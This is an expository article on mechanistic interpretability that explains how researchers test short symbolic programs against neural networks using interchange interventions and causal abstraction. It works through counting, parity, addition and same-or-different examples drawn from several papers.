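# Symbolic programs as hypotheses about trained neural networks

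## What it means to describe a trained network by a program

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs fit the data. Nobody writes down the steps the trained network uses to turn an input into an output, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work them out afterwards. One way is to propose a short computer program that solves the same task, as a hypothesis about how the network solves it, and then test that hypothesis by experimenting on the network's internal states.

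*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) contrasts "reverse engineering", in which researchers take the network apart first and then work out what each part does, with methods in which they start from a proposed set of concepts and look for parts that fit them. Testing a program is a method of the second, top-down kind. Sun and Toneva (2026) write in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that its main weakness is that researchers can automate the matching of program to network but still come up with the candidate programs ad hoc, and for a complex task it may be unclear what a plausible candidate would look like.

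### Rules, types and variables

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, call the programs in question symbolic algorithms. A symbolic algorithm is a procedure given by explicit rules that operate on distinct, typed variables whose values can change. Three lines are enough to show all the parts. This program determines whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s:

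```
odd ← false
for each digit: if the digit is 1, odd ← not odd
output odd
```

The variable here is *odd*, a named place that holds a value. It is typed, meaning that its permitted values, true and false, are fixed in advance. A variable for the number of 1s would need a different type, the whole numbers. The variable is also mutable, so the program can overwrite its value while it runs. On the input 1 0 1, the value goes from false to true, stays true, and returns to false. The rules are the instructions that determine each new value, and they are the same for every string. In a program with two or more variables, "distinct" means that each has its own value, and changing one does not change the others unless a rule connects them.

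*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) treats each guess at how a task might be solved as a separate algorithm, with input variables, output variables and inner variables between them. Anyone can observe a network's inputs and outputs, so the inner variables make the algorithm an informative hypothesis about the network.

### What a network holds inside

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function and passes a new list to the next layer. These numbers are called activations, and each position in the list is a neuron, or unit. The hidden state is the vector of all activations at a given layer and step. It has no labels, such as *odd*, to show what the activations represent.

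A researcher also can't count on finding one neuron per variable. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) report that researchers have largely given up the old idea of a "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires only at the thought of one's grandmother. One neuron often helps encode several things, and one piece of information spreads over many neurons. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) makes the same point about activation vectors, whose individual dimensions often have no interpretation of their own. Researchers therefore look for a subspace, a set of directions in the hidden state. If two neurons have activations *a* and *b*, the sum *a* + *b* measures the state along a direction that belongs to neither neuron, and a variable may well lie along it. A part of the hidden state that plays the causal role of one program variable is called a neural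 variable.

Networks that process sequences come in two main designs, which differ in how they get at the past. A recurrent network carries one hidden state forward and updates it with each new symbol:

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*h*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the symbol at step *t* and *h*ₜ is the hidden state before the network processes that symbol. The network can retain information about earlier symbols only through *h*, much as the three-line program retains only the current value of *odd*. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM) are both recurrent. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, computes its prediction from the whole history *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ at every step. Its attention mechanism moves information between positions in the sequence, so it can compute each answer afresh without keeping a running value. A program that updates a variable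 step by step is therefore a natural first guess for a recurrent network, but it is more likely to be wrong for a transformer.

### A trivial claim and a substantive one

Every artificial neural network already runs as a computer program. Its code multiplies the weights and activations, and it has typed, mutable variables. In that sense every network implements a program, and Grant and colleagues set this claim aside as trivial. Training does not change the code, so the claim is equally true of a network with random weights and does not describe what a trained network has learned.

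Millière and Buckner use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for the mistake of describing a language model as matrix multiplication or next-word prediction and assuming that this settles how it works. A complete mathematical description of a large model is possible in principle, but in their view it would explain nothing about the model's behaviour in a particular context. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) describe a similar difficulty in *Causal Abstraction*. We already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, down to each weight, but people still cannot work out from them the principles on which it operates.

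The substantive claim is that training has produced a simpler procedure, with a handful of variables, that accounts for what the network does on some task. This claim can be false. It can also be only roughly true, because a network that learns gradually from examples need not match a tidy program exactly. Grant and colleagues expect approximate matches to be common, and they warn against treating symbolic rules as a complete explanation even when they are useful.

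### Why correct answers are not enough

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. One program for the task adds *x* and *y*, then adds *z*. Another adds *y* and *z*, then adds *x*. Both give the same total for every input, so comparing their outputs can't distinguish them. They differ only in the intermediate sum, which for the input 1, 2, 3 is 3 in the first program and 5 in the second.

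Sun and Toneva deliberately built networks with this property. The networks' task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva devised six procedures, of which four sort the list and compare it with the ordered sequence, and two look for duplicates by counting. They coded each procedure into a transformer and generated 100 variants of each, and all 600 networks scored above 96%. Because they put the procedures in by hand, the result shows that such networks can exist, but not what training would have produced.

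*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from trained networks. He, Wu and colleagues trained 30 GRUs on the odd-or-even task from the program above, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. For each network, they then found the smallest set of hidden units that carried the running answer from one input to another in more than 90% of trials. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. This is a smaller difference than the one between sorting and counting, because the same three-line program would describe a network whether the variable *odd* was stored in two units or four. Still, perfect accuracy did not show where a network stored the answer. The paper also proves that any recurrent network has a non-recurrent counterpart that behaves identically over any chosen number of steps. In one such pair, input and output data gave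 no evidence about which network was which, while recordings from a single interior unit favoured the right one by 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

The common method for looking inside a network is a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property off the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare the situation to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could recover the word from the ripples, but it would be odd to conclude that the pond represents the word. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) constructed a small network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no effect on the output. To learn what a network uses, researchers have to change its internal state and see how the output changes.

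### Swapping internal states

An intervention sets a variable or an activation to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. Programmers do this routinely when they pause a program in a debugger, overwrite a variable and resume. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, observe that debugging already treats a program's variables as causes and effects. The same operation therefore makes sense in both the program and the network.

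An interchange intervention runs the program or network on one input, the base input, but sets a variable to the value it has in a run on another input, the source input. The resulting output is the counterfactual behaviour.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues use the example of a network that adds three numbers. They hypothesize that the network adds the first two numbers and holds their sum at some location in its hidden layers. The base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 6.

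1. In the program, the source run gives a partial sum of 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Put into the base run, this 9 meets the base's own third number, and the program outputs 9 + 3 = 12 where it would otherwise have output 6.
3. In the network, the experimenter runs the source input and copies the activations at the supposed location.
4. The experimenter then runs the base input, overwrites the activations at that location with the copy, and lets the network finish.

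If the network outputs 12, the trial counts as a success. An output of 6 would suggest that the location does not affect the answer, while 15, the full source total, would suggest that the location carries all three numbers.

The example also shows why one trial is weak evidence. Under the rival hypothesis that the location holds the sum of the second and third numbers, the source run gives 5 + 6 = 11, the base contributes its 1, and the predicted output is again 12. A source of 4, 5, 9 separates the two hypotheses, because the original still predicts 12 while the rival predicts 15. Experimenters therefore run many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the program predicts. If 870 of 1,000 swaps match the prediction, the IIA is 0.87. Ordinary accuracy instead measures how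 often the network answers correctly without interventions.

Many researchers call this operation activation patching. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with a language model that completes "The capital of Germany is". The experimenter replaces one component's activations with those from a run on the same sentence about France. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, that component carries information the model uses to answer. An advantage of taking activations from a real run, rather than making them up, is that the network does produce them for some input.

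The measure is limited because, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out, it compares only the outputs of the network and the program. For example, a second program for the odd-or-even task could count the 1s and check only at the end whether the count is odd. Swapping its count always leads to the same output as swapping *odd* in the first program, so an IIA measured on those swaps cannot distinguish the two programs.

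### A counting task, and what a program is for

Grant and colleagues tested programs against networks trained to count. A network receives 1 to 20 demonstration tokens (a token is one symbol in a sequence) and then a trigger token. It must then produce as many response tokens as there were demonstration tokens, followed by an end token, although no token stands for a number.

One result from Grant and colleagues shows why subspaces and interventions both matter. In an LSTM with 20 neurons, the activity of two neurons followed the count so closely that a plot might have suggested they were the count variable. But when the researchers copied both neurons' activations from source runs into base runs, the IIA was 0.399, and the wrong answers had no consistent pattern, such as being off by one. When they instead swapped a single coordinate, found by a search procedure and computed from the whole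 hidden state, the IIA for the count was 0.826. The network did hold something like a count, but it could not be reliably identified from those two neurons.

Grant and colleagues say that describing a network by a program can help explain, predict and control its behaviour. Suppose the program keeps one count that rises with each demonstration token and falls with each response token. We would then explain why the network stops where it does by saying that the count has reached zero. The program also predicts what the network will do with quantities that were not in its training data, and Grant and colleagues held back 4, 9, 14 and 17 to test such predictions. To control the length of the response, one overwrites the count partway through. These uses fit the account that Geiger and colleagues adopt in their work on computational explanation. On that account, explaining something means finding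 what makes a difference to it, being able to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, and gaining some power to change it.

Researchers can sometimes control a network through a program's variable even when it is doubtful that the network itself has that variable. In a version of the task that used the same symbol for demonstration and response, Grant and colleagues could steer their GRUs through a count variable in about 37% of trials with their first, stricter method, and in more than 95% with a more flexible way of re-expressing the hidden state. They concluded that one can recover and manipulate a count in these networks, but declined to conclude that the networks have a distinct count variable of their own.

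## Writing rival programs and deriving what each predicts

Suppose a researcher guesses that a network counts up during the demonstration and down during the response. The guess becomes testable once it predicts what happens when an experimenter changes the count partway through. To get such predictions, the researcher rewrites the guess as a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables.

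In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define a causal model by its variables, the values each variable can take, and a rule for computing each one. The rules determine the causal arrows. *Y* is a direct cause of *X* if changing *Y* alone can change the value that the rule for *X* computes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also requires the program to give the task's correct output for every input when there are no interventions. Rival programs that meet this condition all give the same outputs without interventions, so only interventions can distinguish them.

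A mutable variable needs one extra step. The instruction "Count ← Count + 1" computes Count from Count, which makes the variable its own cause, and Geiger and colleagues define interchange interventions only for models without such loops. The remedy is to unroll the variable over time, so that each step has its own causal variable, Count₀, Count₁, Count₂ and so on, all with the same rule:

Countₜ = Countₜ₋₁ + 1 if token *t* is a demonstration token, Countₜ₋₁ − 1 if it is a response token, and Countₜ₋₁ otherwise.

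Setting Count₅ now has a definite meaning. Count₀ to Count₄ keep their values, and the program computes Count₆ from the new value. Grant and colleagues intervene this way at a single step, drawing the steps in the base and source sequences independently, so the count at step 5 of one sequence may take its value from step 10 of another.

Candidate programs can come from several places. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues recommend looking in linguistics and cognitive science. They studied a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. An algorithm had labelled the network's training pairs by comparing the two sentences phrase by phrase. From that algorithm they wrote a family of simpler programs, each of which computes one intermediate comparison, such as the one between the two object phrases, and derives the answer from it. Grant and colleagues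 wrote one of their counting programs after plotting a network's hidden states. This program covers a fixed distance of 20 during the response by adjusting its step size. After 4 demonstration tokens, for example, each response token advances it by 5. Other researchers extract programs from a network's weights.

### Three programs for the counting task

Grant and colleagues mainly compare three programs. As written below, each program runs once for every token it reads. The next token is random during the demonstration, so the programs make definite predictions only from the trigger token on.

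**Up-Down** keeps one number, the difference between demonstration and response tokens so far.

```
Count: 0 to 20.  Phase: demonstration or response.

at the start:         Count ← 0, Phase ← demonstration
demonstration token:  Count ← Count + 1
trigger token:        Phase ← response
response token:       Count ← Count − 1
if Phase = response:  output end if Count = 0,
                      otherwise output a response token
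```

**Up-Up** keeps two numbers and compares them.

```
Demo Count, Resp Count: 0 to 20.  Phase: demonstration or response.

at the start:         Demo Count ← 0, Resp Count ← 0,
                      Phase ← demonstration
demonstration token:  Demo Count ← Demo Count + 1
trigger token:        Phase ← response
response token:       Resp Count ← Resp Count + 1
if Phase = response:  output end if Resp Count = Demo Count,
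                      otherwise output a response token
```

**Context Distributed** keeps no running number. It goes back to the whole input at every step.

```
Input Value of each token: +1, −1 or 0.

at every step:
    for every token so far:
        Input Value ← +1 for a demonstration token,
                      −1 for a response token, 0 for any other
    Sum ← total of the Input Values
    if the input contains the trigger token:
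        output end if Sum = 0, otherwise output a response token
```

All three programs stop at the right place for every quantity, but they differ in what each step passes to the next. One passes a difference, one passes a pair of counts, and one passes nothing.

### Working out the swaps

Suppose that in the base run the network has read 3 demonstration tokens and the trigger token and has given 1 response, so 2 responses remain. In the source run it has read 7 demonstration tokens and given 2 responses, so 5 remain.

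Under Up-Down, Count is 2 in the base run and 5 in the source run. Replacing the 2 with the 5 makes the program count down from 5, so it gives 5 more responses. Under Up-Up, swapping Demo Count changes the base's 3 to 7 but leaves its Resp Count at 1, so 6 responses remain. Swapping Resp Count instead changes the 1 to 2 and leaves Demo Count at 3, so 1 response remains.

The experimenter can also replace the whole current state. Up-Down then continues from a Count of 5, and Up-Up from counts of 7 and 2, which again leaves 5 responses. Context Distributed is unaffected because at the next step it again adds up the base's own tokens, which the swap did not change.

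| What the experimenter replaces | Program | Values after the swap | Responses still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three | Those of the base | 2 |
| Count | Up-Down | Count 5 | 5 |
| Demo Count | Up-Up | Demo Count 7, Resp Count 1 | 6 |
| Resp Count | Up-Up | Demo Count 3, Resp Count 2 | 1 |
| Whole current state | Up-Down | Count 5 | 5 |
| Whole current state | Up-Up | Demo Count 7, Resp Count 2 | 5 |
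| Whole current state | Context Distributed | Sum 3 − 1, recomputed | 2 |

Replacing the whole state thus separates Context Distributed from the other two programs, but it cannot separate Up-Down from Up-Up. For that, the experimenter has to swap single variables, and the evidence is lopsided. A network that follows Up-Down exactly holds nothing that could turn the base's 2 remaining responses into 6, so it must fail the Demo Count test. A network that follows Up-Up can pass the Count test, however, because Count is simply Demo Count minus Resp Count, and swapping both together has the same effect as swapping Count. A high score for Count therefore does not rule out Up-Up unless the scores for Demo Count and Resp Count are low. (In Grant and colleagues' experiments, recurrent networks mostly fitted Up-Down best, while transformers recomputed.)

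### Choosing source inputs that separate the rivals

The numbers in the example are not arbitrary. Let the base have *d* demonstration tokens and *r* responses, and the source *d*′ and *r*′. The responses still to come are then:

- *d* − *r* with no swap
- *d*′ − *r*′ after swapping Count
- *d*′ − *r* after swapping Demo Count
- *d* − *r*′ after swapping Resp Count

If base and source have given the same number of responses, the predictions for Count and Demo Count are the same, even though the two variables are different quantities. For example, a source with 7 demonstration tokens and 1 response would have given a prediction of 6 for both. If the two runs have the same number of demonstration tokens, swapping Demo Count should change nothing. One of the examples that Grant and colleagues print for Demo Count replaces a 3 with a 3, so a location that the network ignores would pass the test.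 Such a trial still has limited use, because it would fail if the location also carried another variable that differs between the two runs.

The Count swap in the worked example does not distinguish a location that holds only Count from one that holds the entire state, because it predicts 5 responses, the same number the source run would have produced anyway. A source that has read 7 demonstration tokens but no trigger token would separate the two cases. With this source, swapping Count alone should produce 7 responses, whereas swapping the whole state also copies the demonstration phase, so the program goes back to producing demonstration tokens.

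Testing the Phase variable also requires runs in different phases. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, the base run has 1 demonstration token and 1 response, so it is ready to end. If the experimenter copies in the demonstration phase, Up-Down predicts that the run returns to that phase with Count at 0. After one more demonstration token and a trigger token, the network should give exactly one response.

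The same care helps in other tasks. In the earlier example of adding three numbers, two orders of addition gave the same prediction for the base 1, 2, 3 and the source 4, 5, 6. An illustration in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), with the base 4, 2, 8 and the source 3, 9, 7, has the same weakness. If the program adds the first two numbers first, replacing its partial sum with the source's gives 12 + 8 = 20 (the paper prints 19 because of an addition error). A program that starts with the last two numbers also gives 20, from 16 + 4. Only a program that starts with the first and last numbers gives a different result, 10 + 2 = 12. If the source's last number is changed from 7 to 6, the three orders predict 20, 19 and 11, all different from the base's total of 14 and the source's total of 18.

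In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) designed inputs of this kind for language models that answer questions about a list. The base list pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The source list pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They compared three programs, each with a single inner variable.

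- The positional program stores the place of the relevant pair in the list. The source puts Ann second, so after the swap the program returns the base's second item, jam.
- The lexical program stores the name in the question. It looks up Ann in the base list and returns ale.
- The reflexive program stores a pointer to the answer itself and returns pie.

Without a swap the answer is tea, so each program predicts a different answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that pie is also the source's correct answer, so these inputs cannot distinguish a pointer to the answer from an answer the model has already computed. They needed a separate experiment to tell the two apart.

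### Programs that no intervention separates

Some pairs of programs can't be distinguished by any choice of source input. Grant and colleagues point out that every program has infinitely many causally equivalent versions. Up-Down could add 1 to Count and immediately subtract it at every step without changing any prediction. It could also store the count as a negative number, counting down to −3 and back up to 0. A swap would carry the negative value across and the rules would treat it in the same way, so the predictions would still be the same. Causally equivalent programs count as one hypothesis, and a successful test supports all of them equally.

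Small coding choices can still turn one hypothesis into two. In Grant and colleagues' published pseudocode for Context Distributed, the trigger token has a value of −1 and the sum leaves out the latest token. These two differences from the version above cancel out on ordinary runs, but not when an experimenter copies the trigger token's value into a response token. In the version above, this raises the response token's value from −1 to 0 and adds one response. In the published pseudocode, the value stays at −1 and nothing changes. Grant and colleagues swap values only at demonstration and response tokens, so this case does not arise in their data, but a researcher who allowed such swaps would have to decide which version to test.

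### What a variable's type allows

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues let an intervention set a variable only to values in its range. The variable's type therefore determines which experiments can test the program. An experimenter may set Count to 5 but not to 2.5, because Up-Down makes no prediction for a count of 2.5 and no result there could refute it.

Limiting each variable to a range does not exclude every meaningless combination of values. A Demo Count of 3 and a Resp Count of 5 are each permitted, but together they describe a network that has already given two responses too many. Up-Up as written above would never stop from that state, because Resp Count has passed Demo Count and can no longer equal it. If the last rule instead checked whether Resp Count was at least Demo Count, the program would stop at once. The two versions behave differently only in states that the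 task never produces.

Grant and colleagues remove such cases from their data. They drop swaps that would leave Resp Count above Demo Count in the response phase. For swaps of an Input Value during the demonstration, they require at least 2 demonstration tokens so that the sum can't fall below zero. If a swap leaves the base in the demonstration phase, they choose at random how many more demonstration tokens follow, without letting the count exceed the task's maximum. They acknowledge that this step makes the trials not strictly counterfactual, because the continuation changes along with the swapped variable. Each exclusion also narrows the claim, because a match no longer covers the network's behavior in the excluded states.

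### How much of the program has to be written down

Interchange intervention accuracy compares only outputs, so a program's inner steps matter only for working out the expected answer. Researchers usually obtain that answer by running the whole program. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, each test pair comes with the program's output after the swap. *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, by Muratore and Mathis, lets the researcher state the expected answer directly. Its "semantic program" lists one possible answer for each value of the variable and gives a rule for which answer should follow a swap.

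One example is a multiple-choice question about the colour of coconuts, with options labelled X, C, P and A. The correct option, brown, is second. The variable is the position of the correct option, the list is X, C, P, A, and the rule is that the base question takes the source question's position. If the correct option in the source question is fourth, the base answer should change from C to A. The researcher need not explain how the model finds the correct option, or even know which option is correct, because the method reads the position from the model's own probabilities. If the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and the other labels 0.05 each, rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 0.82 for the second position and 0.06 for each of the others. The rule can also include a condition. For example, swapping a city's continent should change the answer to a question about its continent, but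 not the answer to one about its language.

Muratore and Mathis then trained a subspace so that swapping it produced the expected answers. They compared their method with distributed alignment search (DAS), which also learns a subspace but takes its expected answers from a full program. Across twelve comparisons on multiple-choice and addition tasks from MIB, their best layer matched or beat DAS's published accuracy in ten and fell about a point short in two. DAS had less data and shorter training in those published results, so the comparison favours the new method. With equal training on one multiple-choice variable, three versions of the new method scored between 89.0% and 92.0%, against 91.7% for DAS.

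DAS won all six comparisons on RAVEL, a task about the continents, countries and languages of cities. This is likely because the model's own probabilities made poor targets. For continents, the model's top choice was the right value on only 43.8% of prompts.

A further experiment varied the choice of training sources. Shuffling which source went with which base lowered performance by 0.07 points when the targets came from the model and by 1.34 when they came from the full program. Drawing the sources from a narrower set of prompts lowered it by 5.63. Varied sources thus mattered more than careful pairing for learning a subspace. This does not apply to tests between rival programs, where a pair is useful only if the programs' predictions differ.

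The approach's advantage is clearest where nobody can write a short program, as with school science questions. Muratore and Mathis used a model that answered about 80% of their training questions correctly. They trained one subspace on the model's own probabilities and another on the correct answers, then swapped each subspace's values from a source question into a base question, using held-out questions. In the 111 pairs where the model got the source question wrong, it gave that wrong answer to the base question 85.9% of the time with the first subspace and 72.1% with the second. A program that is always right describes the task, so it is a worse guide to the network where the network makes mistakes.

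Because the researcher fixes the list of answers in advance, they can also request a value without any source input. After joint training for swaps and requests, the multiple-choice model gave the requested answer in 94.8% of held-out cases. For the carry in addition problems, the figure was 63.7%, where chance is 50%.

For some variables, leaving out the inner steps saves little work. The list of answers for the carry in 47 + 28 is 75 with the carry and 65 without it, and writing down the 65 requires knowing what a carry does to a sum. Muratore and Mathis also expect that more abstract variables may not have a clean list of answers. They caution that more than one subspace can satisfy the rule, and that a subspace that satisfies it may change the output by a route unrelated to the variable.

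On the counting task, the method would not distinguish Up-Down from Up-Up. The list for Count would contain the possible numbers of remaining responses, and the rule would be that the base takes the source's number. In the worked example this rule predicts 5, which is also what Up-Up predicts when both of its counts are replaced. A rule that predicts 6 would separate the programs, but to derive it the researcher has to subtract the base's responses from the source's demonstration tokens, which is already the essential part of Up-Up. Unlike a list of answers and a rule for one variable, a full program also predicts what happens when an experimenter changes several variables at once and what the network will do with untested inputs.

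## Stating exactly what must match between program and network

A researcher who says that a network implements a program may mean that the two match in their outputs, in the information they hold, or in what happens after an intervention. These claims need different amounts of evidence.

### From equal outputs to equal effects

The weakest standard is that the program and the network give the same output for every input. It does not constrain the inner variables, and all three counting programs meet it.

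A second standard also requires that a researcher be able to read the variable's value off the activations. Meeting it doesn't guarantee that the network uses that value. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues build a small network that adds three numbers *i*, *j* and *k*. Its three hidden units hold *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*, and the output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output copies the second unit. A probe can read the partial sum *i* + *j* off the first unit without error, but that unit has no effect on the output. In the earlier test, with the base 1, 2, 3 and the source 4, 5, 6, overwriting the first unit with the source's 9 leaves the output at 6, whereas a program that uses the partial sum would output 12.

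This gap also appears in trained networks. The same paper's study of sentence pairs mainly used BERT, a language model from Google. Probes detected the comparison between the two object phrases at nearly every location Geiger and colleagues examined, but interchange interventions worked at only a few.

The third standard is that interventions on matched parts of the program and network have matching effects. The adding network fails this standard. To apply it, a researcher has to specify which part of the network corresponds to each variable, which activations correspond to each value, and which interventions count. The standard also cannot distinguish between causally equivalent programs.

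### The formal condition

In their work on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues write a causal model as a pair *M* = (**V**, *F*), where **V** is the set of variables with their permitted values and *F* is the set of rules. If the model has no loops, one can compute every variable's value by starting from those that depend on no others and working forward. Run(*M*) is the complete list of these values.

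An intervention *i* replaces the rules of some variables with constants, and *M*ᵢ is the resulting model. Supplying an input is also an intervention, because the input variables are set to 0 by default.

Their example is a task that psychologists have used to study how children and animals compare relations. Given two pairs of objects, are the pairs alike in being same or different? With digits for objects, the program is:

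```
B1 ← 1 if A1 = A2, otherwise 0
B2 ← 1 if A3 = A4, otherwise 0
C  ← 1 if B1 = B2, otherwise 0
```

For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first two values are equal and the last two are different, so B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and the answer C is 0.

Let *L* be a detailed, low-level model such as a network, and *H* a high-level model such as this program. Relating them takes two maps. The map *τ* turns a complete list of low-level values into a list of high-level values, and *ω* turns a low-level intervention into a high-level one. *H* is an exact transformation of *L* if, for every low-level intervention *i* that *ω* covers,

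*τ*(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(i))

The experimenter can intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the result into the program's terms, or translate the intervention first and then run the program. Both procedures must give the same result. The translation maps may leave out some of the network's states and interventions, but they must cover all of the program's. Otherwise the program would have variables or values with no counterpart in the network.

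The equation compares all the program's variables, whereas interchange intervention accuracy compares only outputs. If an experimenter sets Count₅ to 7 in the Up-Down program, an exact transformation requires the network to produce the right number of responses and its later states to translate to the right Count₆ and Count₇.

### Grouping variables and ignoring the rest

Constructive abstraction adds to exact transformation the requirement that each high-level variable match an identifiable part of the network. Each high-level variable *X* has its own group of low-level variables, Π_X, and a map π_X from the group's activations to the values of *X*. The groups cannot overlap, and low-level variables outside every group are ignored. The π maps together determine *τ* and *ω*, and *H* is a constructive abstraction of *L* if *τ* and *ω* satisfy the equation above.

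In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues prove that every such match consists of three steps. The first drops the ignored variables and connects their causes directly to their effects, the second treats each group of variables as one variable, and the third merges activations that stand for the same value.

Not every merger works. In one of their examples, *X* is 0 or 1 and *Y* is *X* + 2. If we merge the two values of *X* but keep the two values of *Y* separate, no rule can compute *Y* from the merged variable, because *Y* may be 2 or 3.

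### A network that matches exactly

Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for the same-or-different task. It uses the function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged. The first hidden layer has two units for each pair:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

*h*₃ = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃)

If the digits in a pair are equal, both of its units are 0. If they differ, one unit is 1 and the other is 0. Write *s* for *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *t* for *h*₃ + *h*₄, so that each is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a differing one. The second hidden layer holds ReLU(*s* − *t*), ReLU(*t* − *s*), *s* and *t*. The output weights are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, which gives:

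*y* = ReLU(|*s* − *t*| − 0.99*s* − 0.99*t*)

The output is 0.01 if exactly one pair differs and 0 otherwise. An output of 0 therefore decodes to the answer 1 ("alike"), and a positive output decodes to the answer 0.

The online version of the paper prints the last two weights as +0.99, which cannot be right. With positive weights, the input 0, 1, 0, 1 would give 1.98 and decode to "not alike", although both pairs differ. The corresponding formula in *Causal Abstraction* has the minus signs.

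With digits as inputs, |*s* − *t*| alone would solve the task. The two negative terms matter in the larger version in *Causal Abstraction*, where random numbers represent each shape and two differing pairs can differ by different amounts. If *s* is 1 and *t* is 0.6, then |*s* − *t*| is 0.4, but subtracting 0.99 × 1.6 makes the total negative, so the output is correctly 0.

To match the program to the network, B1 gets the group *h*₁ and *h*₂, B2 gets *h*₃ and *h*₄, and the second hidden layer is ignored. A group's value is 1 if its two units are equal and 0 if they are not. Here is an interchange intervention on B1:

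| Run | First pair's units | Second pair's units | Network output | Decoded answer | Program's B1, B2, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Source 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Base with the source's B1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The swap changes the program's answer from 0 to 1. It changes the network's output from 0.01 to 0, which decodes to 1, the same as the program's new answer. The base and source runs both give the answer 0, so the network could not have produced this 1 by repeating either run's answer.

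The 16 possible inputs give 256 pairs of base and source for each of B1 and B2. The match holds for all of them because everything after the first hidden layer depends only on *s* and *t*, each of which is 0 or 1 for every input.

### Re-expressing the state first

A trained network is unlikely to be this tidy. Earlier work on a network trained on the same task found no suitable grouping of individual neurons, but a grouping did work after a rotation of the hidden layer. A rotation is one kind of translation, an invertible function that re-expresses a model's state in new variables without losing information. An alignment map is a translation of a network's hidden state that gives program variables their own coordinates.

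*Causal Abstraction* has a small example that shows why this step matters. Two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are each 0 or 1, and the output is 1 only if both are 1. In between, two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

*y*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ + 0.34*x*₂

*y*₂ = −0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

The output rule reverses the rotation, adds the two recovered numbers and checks whether the total is 2. Suppose the base is 0, 1 and the source is 1, 0, and the experimenter wants to replace the base's first value with the source's. Both values would then be 1, so the output should be 1.

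1. The neurons hold (0.34, 0.94) in the base run and (0.94, −0.34) in the source run.
2. Copying the first neuron across gives (0.94, 0.94). The recovered numbers add up to only 1.77, and the output is 0.
3. If the experimenter first reverses the rotation, the two states become (0, 1) and (1, 0).
4. Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1). Rotating it forward again gives (1.28, 0.60), and the output is 1.

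Geiger and colleagues use these two operations to define implementation. A system implements a program if the program is a constructive abstraction of some admissible translation of the system. The definition relates one causal model to another, so someone must describe a brain or other physical system as a causal model before applying it.

Much depends on what counts as "admissible", as another of their examples shows. A circuit has two inner variables. D1 records whether the first pair is the same, D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. Nothing in the circuit uses D1, so overwriting it never changes the output. Yet an invertible translation maps this circuit to the program with B1 and B2, by keeping D1 as B1 and obtaining B2 from whether D1 and D2 are equal.

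Setting B1 to 1 in the program corresponds to setting D1 to 1 and also giving D2 a new rule, which checks only whether the third and fourth inputs are equal. This is a strange intervention, because the experimenter rewrites part of the computation as well as replacing a value. Geiger and colleagues still call this implementation in a minimal sense, because the program is a correct guide to interventions on the circuit. They accept that the program may be a poor explanation of how the circuit solves the task. If any translation is allowed, the definition of implementation rules out almost nothing, so anyone claiming implementation should state which translations they allow.

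Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, note that researchers have not agreed on which of several related notions of abstraction suits which situation. They express many of these notions in one mathematical framework and propose a stricter version of constructive abstraction. Under this version, the program must match the results of interventions, and each of its rules must also correspond to its own piece of the low-level computation. They leave open how often typical examples meet this condition.

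### Why the swapped states come from real inputs

The hand-built network matches the program only on states that some input produces. No input makes *h*₁ and *h*₂ both 1, because *x*₁ cannot be both larger and smaller than *x*₂. Suppose an experimenter forces them both to 1 on the input 0, 0, 0, 0. The two units are equal, so the decoding rule gives B1 the value 1, and the program's answer is 1. But *s* is now 2, so the network's output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which decodes to 0.

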